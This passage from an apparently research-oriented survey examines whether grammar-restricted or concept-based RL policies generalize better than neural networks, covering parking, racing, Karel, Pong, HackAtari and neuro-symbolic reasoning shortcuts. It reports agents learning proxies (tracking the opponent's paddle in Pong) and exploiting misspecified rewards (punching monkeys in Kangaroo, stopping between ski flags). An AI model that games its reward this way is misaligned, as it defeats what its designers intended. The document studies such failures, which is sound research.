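*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that require repeating a manoeuvre, such as driving out of a tight parking space. Its policies are state machines, which are always in one of several modes. Each mode has its own action, and conditions determine when the policy changes mode. Each condition compares an observation with a learned number, and conditions can be joined with "and" and "or".

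In one mode of the learned parking policy, the car drives forward and to the left until it is about 0.3 units from the car in front. It then switches to a second mode and reverses to the right until it is about as close to the car behind. It alternates between these two modes until it can leave the space, then straightens up. The same state machine works in tighter spaces by repeating the two modes more times.

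Inala and colleagues could not learn such policies by adjusting their parameters directly, because the search got stuck even on the training tasks. Instead, a teacher uses a known model of how the car moves to compute a good sequence of manoeuvres for each starting position. The state machine learns to reproduce these sequences, the teacher revises them to be easier to copy, and the process repeats.

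Inala and colleagues compared state machines with neural networks on six control tasks, holding back harder versions for testing. The state machines succeeded in every test on four of the tasks, including parking. The networks mostly did well in training but poorly on the harder versions. They also generalized on two tasks, but took longer to reach the goal. The researchers trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training.

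They also varied how tight the parking spaces were in training. Adding tighter spaces improved the network's performance on the test spaces up to a point, then reduced it because the network could no longer learn the training tasks well. State machines trained on a narrower range of spaces sometimes beat networks trained on the full range, so restricting the policy's form seems to have helped in a way that extra variety in training did not.

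*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) similarly reports that programs learned from five or fewer demonstrations generalized perfectly in six grid games, while convolutional networks did not.

### Repeating the racing comparison

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained neural drivers with a more cautious reward. At each moment, the reward is

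β·v·cos θ − |v·sin θ| − v·|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The original experiments had β = 1, and the cautious version has β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula reduces to v(β − |d|). With β = 1, going faster therefore pays until the car is a full unit from the centre, but with β = 0.5 it pays only within half a unit.

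The researchers trained 30 networks on the easier track, G-Track-1, and 13 of them learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76 percent also completed one new track and 69 percent completed the other. Only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete the harder track, Aalborg, but all 4 also completed both new tracks. The lap times for the program and the original network come from Verma and colleagues.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
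|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

Networks can therefore generalize to these tracks, even with all 29 sensors as input. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs would crash too, had the search found any. If they are right, the grammar helped mainly by making the programs drive more slowly.

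The lap times only partly support this. On G-Track-1, the program was seven seconds slower than the original network, and it finished both new tracks in all three runs. The cautious networks were 16 seconds slower than the program, yet about a quarter of them failed on one new track and almost a third on the other. Low speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and smoother steering may have contributed. A fairer test would compare programs and networks with the same lap time in training.

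The cautious reward also changes which behavior training reinforces. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, the program and the neural network had the same reward, and only the program finished the new tracks. That result is still valid, but it no longer supports the view that neural networks cannot generalize in this way.

The neural driver from 2018 is also an old baseline. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single neural policy in Gran Turismo 7, a much more realistic simulator, and found that it generalized reliably to cars it had never driven.

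### A small network with a program's inputs

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local perceptions that a program can use, plus the robot's last action as its only memory. The last action matters in the stair-climbing task because a robot going up and one going down can have identical surroundings. They trained the network on small grids, tested it on 100-by-100 grids, and compared it with LEAPS. The other tasks were to put a marker on every cell that already had one (TopOff), collect a marker from each corner (FourCorner), and collect one from every cell (Harvester).

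| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, large grid | Network, small grid | Network, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network matched or beat the programs on every task, but it was restricted too, so this result doesn't clearly count against restricting policies to a grammar. The network's inputs are four yes-or-no perceptions and the last action, which has five possible values, giving 16 × 5 = 80 situations. Whatever its weights, the network is equivalent to a table with 80 rows, plus a few for the first step, when there is no last action. It cannot learn "go to column 12", for example, because none of its inputs depends on the column.

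The researchers had in effect given the network the grammar's vocabulary without its rules for building programs. The result therefore suggests that the vocabulary produced much of the generalization that earlier work had attributed to programs. Rajabpour and colleagues similarly propose that removing inputs also removes correlations that hold only in training.

However, sharing the program's vocabulary was not enough for a network to generalize. In the LEAPS experiments, the network with memory had the same perceptions as the program, but it learned the small maze perfectly and failed in the large one. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that such networks are harder to train, which fits its poor results on several small grids but not its perfect score in the small maze. Perhaps its memory let it learn a routine that worked only at that size. If so, the simpler network, which could remember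 only one action, benefited from its restricted form as well as its vocabulary.

Two other recent papers suggest that vocabulary matters. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that policies trained by gradient descent generalize well when researchers choose a suitable language for describing states. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links generalization across problem sizes to smaller sets of abstract states. The second paper also notes that generalization has limits for any learner. An agent that learns long division, for example, may learn nothing useful for navigation, however much data it has.

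### Parking again

In the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 units between the parked cars and tested them on gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. They tried each one from 100 starting positions.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
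| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in testing | 16% | 18% |

These figures can support opposite conclusions. The state machines lost less of their success after the shift, and two of them solved every test position, while no network did. But the networks had a slightly higher average success rate in the test, and the difference in perfect scores is weak evidence. If each network had the same 1-in-15 chance of being perfect, there would still be about a 36 percent chance that none of the 15 was.

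Most state machines failed even in training, but the original paper's figures did not show this because they came from the best of five runs. At the rate Rajabpour and colleagues found, 2 perfect runs in 30, a set of five would include a perfect one only about 30 percent of the time. Picking the best run is reasonable if designers can identify it before deployment, perhaps from its training performance, but the result then reflects the method's best performance rather than its typical performance.

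In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the later version of the re-examination, Rajabpour and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that networks can match or exceed the generalization of programs on all three benchmarks, including parking.

### The sparse maze

Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task on which programs should have an advantage. In an ordinary Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can reach the goal by following the wall on its right. Their sparse maze has corridors two cells wide, and following the wall no longer works reliably. Finding the shortest path requires keeping track of which cells have already been searched, for example in a queue, and neural networks have difficulty learning to use a queue.

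The researchers searched for a program with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes new versions of a function and an evaluator scores them. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, an algorithm that examines every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes. Networks with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 runs.

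This is the largest difference in the re-examination, but it comes from a single run of FunSearch, and the observations were probably unequal. Rajabpour and colleagues introduce the task as one where the agent senses only the cells around it. The winning program, however, uses the complete map of walls and the exact position of the goal to plan its whole route before moving. The prompt explained how to access both. Observations were also unequal in Karel, where networks did badly partly because they received more information than the programs.

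The sparse maze also doesn't test a small grammar, because FunSearch wrote in Python, a general-purpose language that can express almost any policy, including wrong ones. Its advantage came from a language model that could supply a well-known algorithm and a prompt that specified a policy able to solve the maze from any starting configuration. The networks had to infer the task from rewards and did not learn even the small mazes, so they lacked the skill from the start rather than failing to generalize it.

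### Vocabulary, form and search

Rajabpour and colleagues' first condition is that a policy that generalizes can be expressed, and their second is that the search can find it. They think the programs and networks in the earlier work could express similar policies, so both met the first condition. On this view, their changes to training helped networks meet the second.

Parking illustrates the difference between the conditions. A state machine can express the repeated manoeuvre, and so could a decision tree that receives its last action as an input or, in principle, a network with memory. All three meet the first condition, but the search for networks didn't find a reliable policy, and the search for state machines seldom did. Inala and colleagues' own experiment shows the same difference, since identical state machines failed in training when the researchers adjusted their numbers directly.

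In racing, removing `if` from the grammar barely changed the lap time on the easier track but added about six seconds on the harder one. When the grammar was enlarged to the full policy language, the search had found nothing after twelve hours. A restriction on form can thus matter mainly because it makes a good policy easier to find. Verma and colleagues didn't test the program without `if` on the new tracks, so it's unclear whether conditionals affected generalization.

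Weaker optimization is the hardest of these effects to separate from the grammar, because most methods for finding programs have been worse at earning reward than methods for training networks, though this is starting to change. Hu and colleagues' DiPRL starts with a mixture of many programs that gradient descent can adjust, and gradually narrows it to one during training. An earlier method selected one program in a single step after training, which could discard useful parts of the mixture. In a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, that step cut the earlier method's score from 0.63 to 0.32, and further training raised it only to 0.66. DiPRL scored 0.95, close to a neural network's 0.97. In a simulated running task with hurdles, DiPRL scored 724 and the network scored −780.

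Programs from DiPRL could test Rajabpour and colleagues' conjecture that earlier programs generalized because their search was too weak to exploit the training tasks. If the conjecture is right, DiPRL's programs should generalize less well, even with the same grammar. Hu and colleagues' main experiments compare rewards on the original tasks and do not include a deliberate shift. They warn, however, that a short program can fail outside the training distribution, and that people may trust it too much because they can read it.

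The two conditions are not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. The corridor grammar with both `to_coin` and `to_right_wall` meets them, yet training does not favour the intended policy. Inala and colleagues had proposed a more demanding pair of conditions in 2020. A class of policies should be "realizable", meaning that it contains a policy that works in every environment, and "identifiable", meaning that a learner can pick out that policy from limited data. The corridor grammar meets only the first.

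### Skills and goals in these tests

Crashing on an unfamiliar track or hitting a neighbouring car in a tighter parking space is a capability failure, because the car can't drive well enough in the new setting. A score of zero on a larger Karel grid is harder to classify. The robot could have become stuck, or it could have gone straight to a place where the marker was in small grids. The published scores record only reward, so they don't show which happened.

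A change of policy can look like a complete loss of skill. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model with two policies, labelled Alice and Bob, that was tested on two sets of items containing the same underlying questions. Rewarding the model on one set improved its accuracy there, but its accuracy on the other set fell to 0 percent. A probe showed that the model now selected the Bob policy almost every time. Since the underlying questions were the same, the paper attributes the collapse to the change of policy, not to lost knowledge.

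These tests therefore bear only indirectly on the hypothesis about goals. They show that limiting an agent's inputs can stop it from depending on features such as grid size, and a proxy might be one of those features. But the designers did not have to decide which of two plausible goals to leave out. In Rajabpour and colleagues' Karel training, the goal also appeared in every possible position for three of the tasks, and everywhere on the grid in five sample mazes for a fourth. Such variety prevents an agent from learning location as a proxy in the first place.

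A small change to the stair-climbing task would make it a test of which goal an agent has learned. In training the marker would always be above the robot, and in the test it would be below. A short program that climbs until it finds a marker would be perfect in training, but in the test it would climb competently away from the marker. The grammar can also express a policy that climbs to the top, turns round and searches on the way down, but that program is longer, so a search that prefers short programs would tend to return the one that fails the test. Researchers could run the same test on the small network with 80 situations and record whether each agent reached the marker, went to the top or got stuck on the way. The program and the network would have the same perceptions, so any difference in their results would have to come from the form of the policy or the search for it.

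## Agents limited to human-named concepts, tested when a proxy breaks

The racing, Karel and parking tests did not separate a proxy from the intended goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) came closer with a test in the video game Pong. Its agents could base their actions only on quantities that people had named in advance. After training, the researchers hid an object whose height on the screen had nearly always matched the ball's. The restricted agent then failed as badly as an ordinary neural network. Only a version whose named quantities excluded that object kept playing well.

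### Objects, relations and a decision tree

A concept-bottleneck model first turns raw input, such as an image, into concepts with human names, then makes its prediction from those concepts alone. Most earlier models of this kind classified images using properties of single objects. Delfosse and colleagues added relations between objects, because an agent in a game usually needs to know where objects are relative to each other.

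At each step, their agent first lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position. A fixed set of human-written functions then computes relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The agent chooses an action based on these relations. In training, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units makes that choice. Afterwards, an algorithm called VIPER builds a decision tree that imitates the network's choices, and the tree then plays the game.

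In simplified notation, the trees for Pong belong to this grammar, where t is a number that the algorithm fits:

```
P → A  |  if R > t then P else P
R → distance_x(O,O) | distance_y(O,O) | speed(O) | ...
O → player | ball | enemy
A → up | down | stay
```

Each decision follows a path through the tree that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steered right because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

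Delfosse and colleagues trained these agents on nine Atari games and compared them with convolutional networks that took pixels as input. The concept agents scored about as well or better on all nine. The researchers read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in images, so there was almost no uncertainty about what each object was.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. Random play averages −20.7. The pixel agent averaged 16.4 and the concept agent 17.2, so both seemed to have learned the game.

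The concept agent's tree, by contrast, largely ignored the ball in the position that the researchers examined and chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then found that the opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. A player that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore almost always level with the ball too. The ball also flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues think made the paddle a more reliable guide.

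They confirmed this with two modified games. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, the opponent is visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, which is when the agent most needs to know where the ball is going. When the opponent was hidden, both the pixel agent and the concept agent dropped to the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before.

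The usual inspection of the pixel agent had not revealed this. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, marked the ball and both paddles. This looks sensible, since a good player might watch all three. The maps show that the opponent's paddle influences the network's decisions, but not how the network uses it.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the concept agent. Its average score in the ordinary game was 17.5, and it could also play the version with the hidden opponent. It won by hitting steep returns that the opponent finds hard to catch.

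The second of those results was close to guaranteed. If an agent has no word for the opponent, hiding the opponent changes none of the agent's inputs. The opponent also plays the same either way, so the agent's score can differ only by chance. The experiment did show that an agent without the word can still learn to play well, which was not obvious beforehand. The edited vocabulary also lacked a few other items, such as colours and the speed relation, but deleting those would not have protected the agent's score when the opponent was hidden.

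### Reading a proxy and deleting it

The Pong result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. The concept agent used human-chosen concepts and human-readable rules, yet it learned the same proxy as the unrestricted network. Its grammar could express both `distance_y(player, ball)` and `distance_y(player, enemy)`, and ordinary games gave it almost no reason to prefer the first. The two-program corridor grammar had the same ambiguity.

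The language did make the proxy visible and easy to remove. Visibility seems the more important advantage, because people who know about the proxy have other ways to fix it. They could, for instance, train a pixel agent in the version where the opponent is invisible. Delfosse and colleagues also tried rewarding a concept agent for keeping its paddle near the ball, and report that such agents don't rely on the opponent, even though their language still includes it.

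Removing a concept from an agent's vocabulary works only if the agent can't rebuild it from the concepts that remain. Delfosse and colleagues suggest, for example, stopping the agent from computing the vertical distance between the two paddles. But a neural network that still receives both positions can subtract one from the other, much as the logic learner rebuilt `wall_right` from `right_of`. When the researchers removed all the relations, the network version did clearly worse in only one of the nine games, while the tree version did worse in six. Deleting the opponent's paddle entirely avoids this problem, because nothing else in the vocabulary gives its position.

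Deletion can also remove useful information. A Pong player might want to know where the opponent is to aim away from it. Against this opponent, steep shots were enough, so the agent lost nothing measurable. Against a better one, the designers might have to choose between letting the agent aim and preventing it from learning the proxy.

It is less clear how well this approach works for proxies nobody suspects. Researchers had tested learning agents on Pong for more than ten years before Delfosse and colleagues reported the problem, which counts in favor of readable policies. But the rule was easy to notice because a player who ignores the ball is obviously doing something strange. People inspecting a policy would probably miss a proxy that looks like a sensible reason.

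A tree's size also affects how easily a person can find a proxy in it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compared several ways of producing decision trees. Trees trained directly had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and actions, while trees distilled from neural networks, with up to eight levels of questions, had about 292. A person can check every branch of a small tree, but in a large one a proxy might control only a few situations that nobody checks.

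The same paper first described the tree that got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Its rules amounted to not stepping into lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. Here too, the restricted form did not prevent the fault, and the paper reports that policies people cannot read got stuck in the same way.

Deleting a word would not have helped in that case, because the wall-following rule refers to an empty square, and an agent meant to walk around lava needs that concept too. Pong was unusually convenient because the proxy had its own name, which the intended policy did not need.

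### What a tree copies from its teacher

Many readable policies are built by imitating a neural network. The racing programs imitate a neural driver, and the trees in Pong imitate the small network. If the network has learned a proxy, the policy that imitates it can copy that proxy.

Whether it does so depends on the student's vocabulary. Suppose a network follows the opponent's paddle, and a tree without a word for the opponent learns to imitate it. In ordinary games, following the ball produces nearly the same moves, so the tree could copy its teacher well by following the ball, as the designers wanted. Conversely, a tree with words for both objects might imitate a ball-following network by following the paddle. Like the racing method, VIPER consults the teacher about positions that the student reaches, but all of these come from ordinary Pong, where the ball and the paddle move almost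 together. Both possibilities are inferences from the 99.6 percent correlation, not experimental results.

Distilling a policy into a tree can also reduce its performance. *Mitigating Information Loss* measured this loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and treats values above 0.8 as large. The difference between the trained policy and the tree distilled from it was 3.4 for trees with up to five levels and 2.5 for trees with up to eight. It was close to zero for trees trained directly, because the trained tree is the policy that acts.

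How much performance drops when a tree replaces the neural network depends heavily on the task. In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, the network scored 241, while the distilled trees scored −197 and −150. The directly trained tree did better, at −57, but was still far below the network. In the lava grid, distilled trees scored as well as the network.

Delfosse and colleagues let the tree itself play, so a person who reads it sees the agent's actual rules. If designers read a distilled tree but deploy the network, either one may rely on a proxy that the other does not use.

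### Kangaroo and the limits of vocabulary

The game Kangaroo has a different fault. According to its documentation, a mother kangaroo must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. But punching the monkeys earns more total reward than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. The concept agent without human guidance averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, but did not complete the level.

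The reward here is wrongly specified, like the one in the boat race, and restricting the grammar doesn't correct it. Training selects the policy that scores highest among those the grammar allows, and here that is the wrong policy. The designers could rule it out by deleting the punch from the list of actions. The agent would then have no defence against monkeys, and training would still select whichever remaining policy scored highest, whether or not it reached the joey.

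Delfosse and colleagues instead changed the reward, using the named concepts to add a reward for moving along the route to the joey, left on some floors and right on others, and a smaller one for moving up. The guided agent completed the level every time, and its average score rose to 4,050.

Named concepts make such rewards easy to write, but the rewards can still be wrong. In the skiing game, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they first rewarded it according to its distance from the two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, and people noticed the fault because the skier was standing still. After the researchers added a reward for speed, the guided agent reached roughly human scores.

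### Wider tests on modified Atari games

The Pong test breaks only one correlation in one game. HackAtari is a larger collection of such changes, which *JAXtari* (2026) describes as controlled modifications made by altering the game's memory. In 2025, researchers used it to test a dozen kinds of agent on 17 games and their variations, 50 configurations in all. Every agent had trained only on the original games. Most variations were meant to make the game easier or to change something that should not matter, such as a colour.

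To check that the changes simplified the games, the researchers also asked non-expert players to try some of the modified versions. The players scored higher on most of them. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, their average score doubled when all the cars stopped.

The table gives typical scores before and after a change. "Object list" is a neural agent that receives the type, position and size of each object. The concept agent is the kind Delfosse and colleagues built.

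| Game and change | People | Pixels | Object list | Concept agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player recoloured | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, player and ball recoloured | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
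| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Bowling, pins moved to the top | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 99 → 8 | 51 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Recolouring ruined the pixel agent in Boxing and Breakout but had no effect on the agents that work from lists of objects. Here the vocabulary did prevent a proxy. The object list does not include colour, so no policy built on it can depend on colour. (The objects came from the game's memory. A detector that worked from images might itself have failed to recognise a red boxer.)

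Agents that received objects instead of pixels still lost most of their score on most changes to the gameplay. The object-list agent's score collapsed in Pong, Freeway, Frostbite, Bank Heist and Bowling. Having objects with human names evidently does not stop an agent from relying on how those objects happened to behave in training.

The concept agents did best overall, with a drop of about 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent on 9 of 15 games. The clearest example is Pong, where the concept agent kept its score when the opponent stopped moving, while the object-list agent fell to the level of random play. An agent with no concept for the opponent would be unaffected by this change.

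These percentages make the concept agents look somewhat better than they are, because an agent that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. In Amidar, the concept agent scored 116 both before and after the change. The pixel agent fell from 1,052 to 271, a loss of almost three quarters, but still finished with more than twice the concept agent's score. In Bowling, the concept agent's original score of 51 was already below the 63 points that random play earned.

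The modified version of Asterix, one of the nine games, also changes how much points are worth. Random play scores 2,063 in the modified version, compared with 219 in the original. The concept agent's score rose from 883 to 4,000, but it fell from about four times the random score to about twice. A fairer summary would compare each agent with random play in both versions of a game and leave out games that the agent had not learned.

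Kangaroo again looks like a reward problem. The pixel agent earned 13,525 points in the original game but none once the dangers were removed, although people found that version much easier. One would expect this result if the agent had learned to punch monkeys, since the modified game had none.

### Positions relative to the player

HackAtari also provides a comparison that changes the vocabulary and little else. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two neural agents with the same architecture on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received positions and velocities relative to an anchor object, normally the player. If the player is at p₀ and an object is at p, the second agent receives the object's position only as p − p₀.

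With relative positions, the agent's typical score in the original games rose from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. On the HackAtari variations it lost 4 percent of its score, compared with 30 percent for the agent with screen positions. Both policies were transformers, a type of neural network, rather than programs. The choice of vocabulary can therefore greatly improve generalization even when the form of the policy is unrestricted, much as it did in the Karel experiments.

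Part of this improvement can be proved. If everything in a scene moves by the same amount, p − p₀ does not change, so the agent must behave as it did before. Such an agent can't learn "go to the middle of the screen" when nothing there marks the middle. But goal misgeneralization usually appears when one object moves and the others do not. If the coin moves and the wall does not, the two scenes look different to the agent, and the proof does not determine which object it will follow.

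Derstroff and colleagues also point out that the agent can use fixed objects as landmarks to work out its own location. It could then pursue a location as a proxy. In Pong, relative positions would even make the known proxy simpler, because the agent would receive the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle as a direct input.

The designer also has to pick a suitable anchor. In a game of tag with distracting objects, the agent that used relative positions made 22.4 catches in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 for the agent that used absolute positions. The gain depended on an anchor relevant to the agent's decisions, and choosing one requires some knowledge of the task, though less than naming the proxy does.

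### Which failures count as goal misgeneralization

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong result as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. But Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that an agent still act capably towards some other goal, and an agent at the level of random play does not obviously do so.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows how to check whether an agent has learned a proxy goal. Besides the intended reward, it measures how well each agent does in ordinary levels and at the proxy goal, which was never used in training. In the maze with keys and chests, it counts the keys each agent carries, since holding more than it can use suggests that the agent has learned the proxy.

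The hidden-opponent test in Pong fails this check. The agent cannot keep level with a paddle it cannot see, so hiding the opponent removes both the proxy and the agent's ability to pursue it. The result is a capability failure, although reliance on a proxy caused it.

The opponent that stops moving makes a better test, because the proxy, the opponent's paddle, stays visible but no longer follows the ball. An agent that had learned to stay level with the opponent would hold its paddle still while the ball went past. It would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, but it would score about as badly as random play. Scores of −15 and −20 therefore cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would need to record how far the agent's paddle was from the ball and from the opponent's paddle each time the ball arrived.

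Reading the tree gives part of the answer without that measurement. If the tree moves the paddle according to the distance between the two paddles, a reader can work out what it will do when the opponent stops. The unedited concept agent is therefore the strongest candidate for goal misgeneralization among these results.

Someone could object that the agent still has the right goal, returning the ball, and only uses the opponent's paddle to find it. Behaviour alone can't distinguish this from having the wrong goal, because both predict the same movements. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is behavioural, so it doesn't require a choice between them.

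| Result | Evidence of competent pursuit of a proxy | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent hidden | none, because the proxy is invisible | capability failure |
| Pong, opponent stops | the unedited tree's rule implies it | probably goal misgeneralization |
| Lava grid, goal or lava moved | weak, because the agent gets stuck | capability failure |
| Boxing and Breakout, recoloured | none | capability failure |
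| Freeway, cars stopped | scores do not show it | unclear |
| Kangaroo, original game | strong, but the reward favours it | wrongly specified reward |

Apparently no one has published a test of a grammar-restricted policy on CoinRun with the coin moved, or on the maze with the cheese. Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy on CoinRun, using a neural agent. They let it continue learning without rewards in levels where the coin had moved, and they report that it then pursued the coin.

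CoinRun would be a difficult test for a concept agent because it is a platform game, and Delfosse and colleagues note that their concepts do not yet cover mazes and platforms. The proxy could also be harder to delete than the one in Pong. A tree that moves right and jumps over obstacles would collect every coin in training, even if its rules included neither the wall nor the coin. A reader might notice that the coin is missing from the rules but could only delete "right", which the agent needs to reach a coin on its right.

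## When the symbols are learned from raw perception

The Atari concept agents received near-perfect lists of objects from the game's memory, so the symbol "ball" reliably referred to the ball. An agent that sees only images needs a detector for each symbol in its grammar, usually a neural network. The grammar fixes how the symbols combine, but training determines what each detector responds to. The link between a symbol and what it refers to is called its grounding. If the grounding is wrong, the program "go to the coin" can take the agent somewhere else.

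Most research on this problem comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Typically, a network extracts named concepts from an image, as in a concept-bottleneck model, and fixed rules derive an answer from those concepts. People usually label only the answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), describes a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly.

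### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

The review's main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. The car can face neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. Suppose the network maps each of these four situations to one combination of learned concepts. With neither, the car must go, and only "no pedestrian, no red light" makes it go, so only one combination works. In each of the other three situations the car must stop, and any of the other three combinations makes it stop. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that always produce the correct action, of which 26 are unintended. One of the 26 maps every situation with a pedestrian to "no pedestrian, red light".

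Collecting more images does not help identify the intended map, because all 27 maps give the right decision in all four situations. Their differences matter when someone reuses the concepts under another rule. For example, an ambulance in an emergency may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Under 15 of the 27 maps, it would drive on despite a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another 8 always detect pedestrians but make the ambulance stop needlessly at a red light. The remaining 4 give the right decision every time, and differ only in whether they label the light red when a pedestrian is present.

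### A coin detector trained by reward

In the corridor example, a grammar containing only `to_coin` removed the risk of learning the wrong goal, assuming that "coin" referred to coins. Suppose instead that a network has to find the coin in an image, and reward is its only training signal. As long as the coin sits at the right wall, a detector that fires on the wall earns the same reward as one that fires on the coin, so the ambiguity that the grammar had removed returns in the detector.

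After the coin moves, this agent runs `to_coin` but goes competently to the wall. That meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Reading the program would not reveal the problem, whereas a reader of the Pong tree could see the opponent's paddle named in it.

The problem grows when the learner also chooses the program. Suppose the grammar has both `to_coin` and `to_right_wall`, and each word's detector can fire on either the coin or the wall. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of program and detectors, all perfect in training. Four of them go to the coin after the shift, but two of those four run `to_right_wall` with a wall detector that fires on the coin.

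*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls such cases joint reasoning shortcuts and reports that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Labelling concepts can make the detectors accurate without producing the right rules. In the corridor, labelling both words would leave two combinations, one for each program, the same ambiguity the grammar had when its words were reliable.

### Four causes

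*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) traces reasoning shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the detectors the network can learn.

A rule allows shortcuts when different combinations of concept values give the same answer. If A and B are each 0 or 1, the rule "answer 2A + B" gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that always answers correctly must have the right concepts. The rule "answer 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, otherwise 0" gives the same answer for three of them, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

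Training data cause shortcuts when they lack situations that distinguish the concepts, as in the corridor. In the review's example, a network learns from two pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled with its sum: a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. It can fit both by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

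The training objective matters. Ordinary training scores only the answer, but some systems must also redraw the image from the concepts. A network that labels both 2 and 5 as "4" cannot do this well, because "4" does not determine which of the two digits to draw.

A more flexible network can learn more wrong maps from raw input to symbols. Suppose the task is to say whether two binary digits differ. If one network sees both digits at once, 16 maps give the right answer in every case, and 15 of them are unintended. If the same network reads each digit separately, only two maps remain, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 1. This restriction reduces wrong groundings, but it applies to the network, not the grammar.

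### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

The review restates a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues about networks trained only on answers. Given unlimited data, any such network that fits the answers as well as possible learns the intended concepts if four conditions hold. Each image must have one correct set of concepts, and each set of concepts must have one correct answer. A count like the one for the car must find only the intended map. The car fails this condition because it has 27 maps. Finally, hedging between concepts that lead to different answers must not make the system more certain of an answer.

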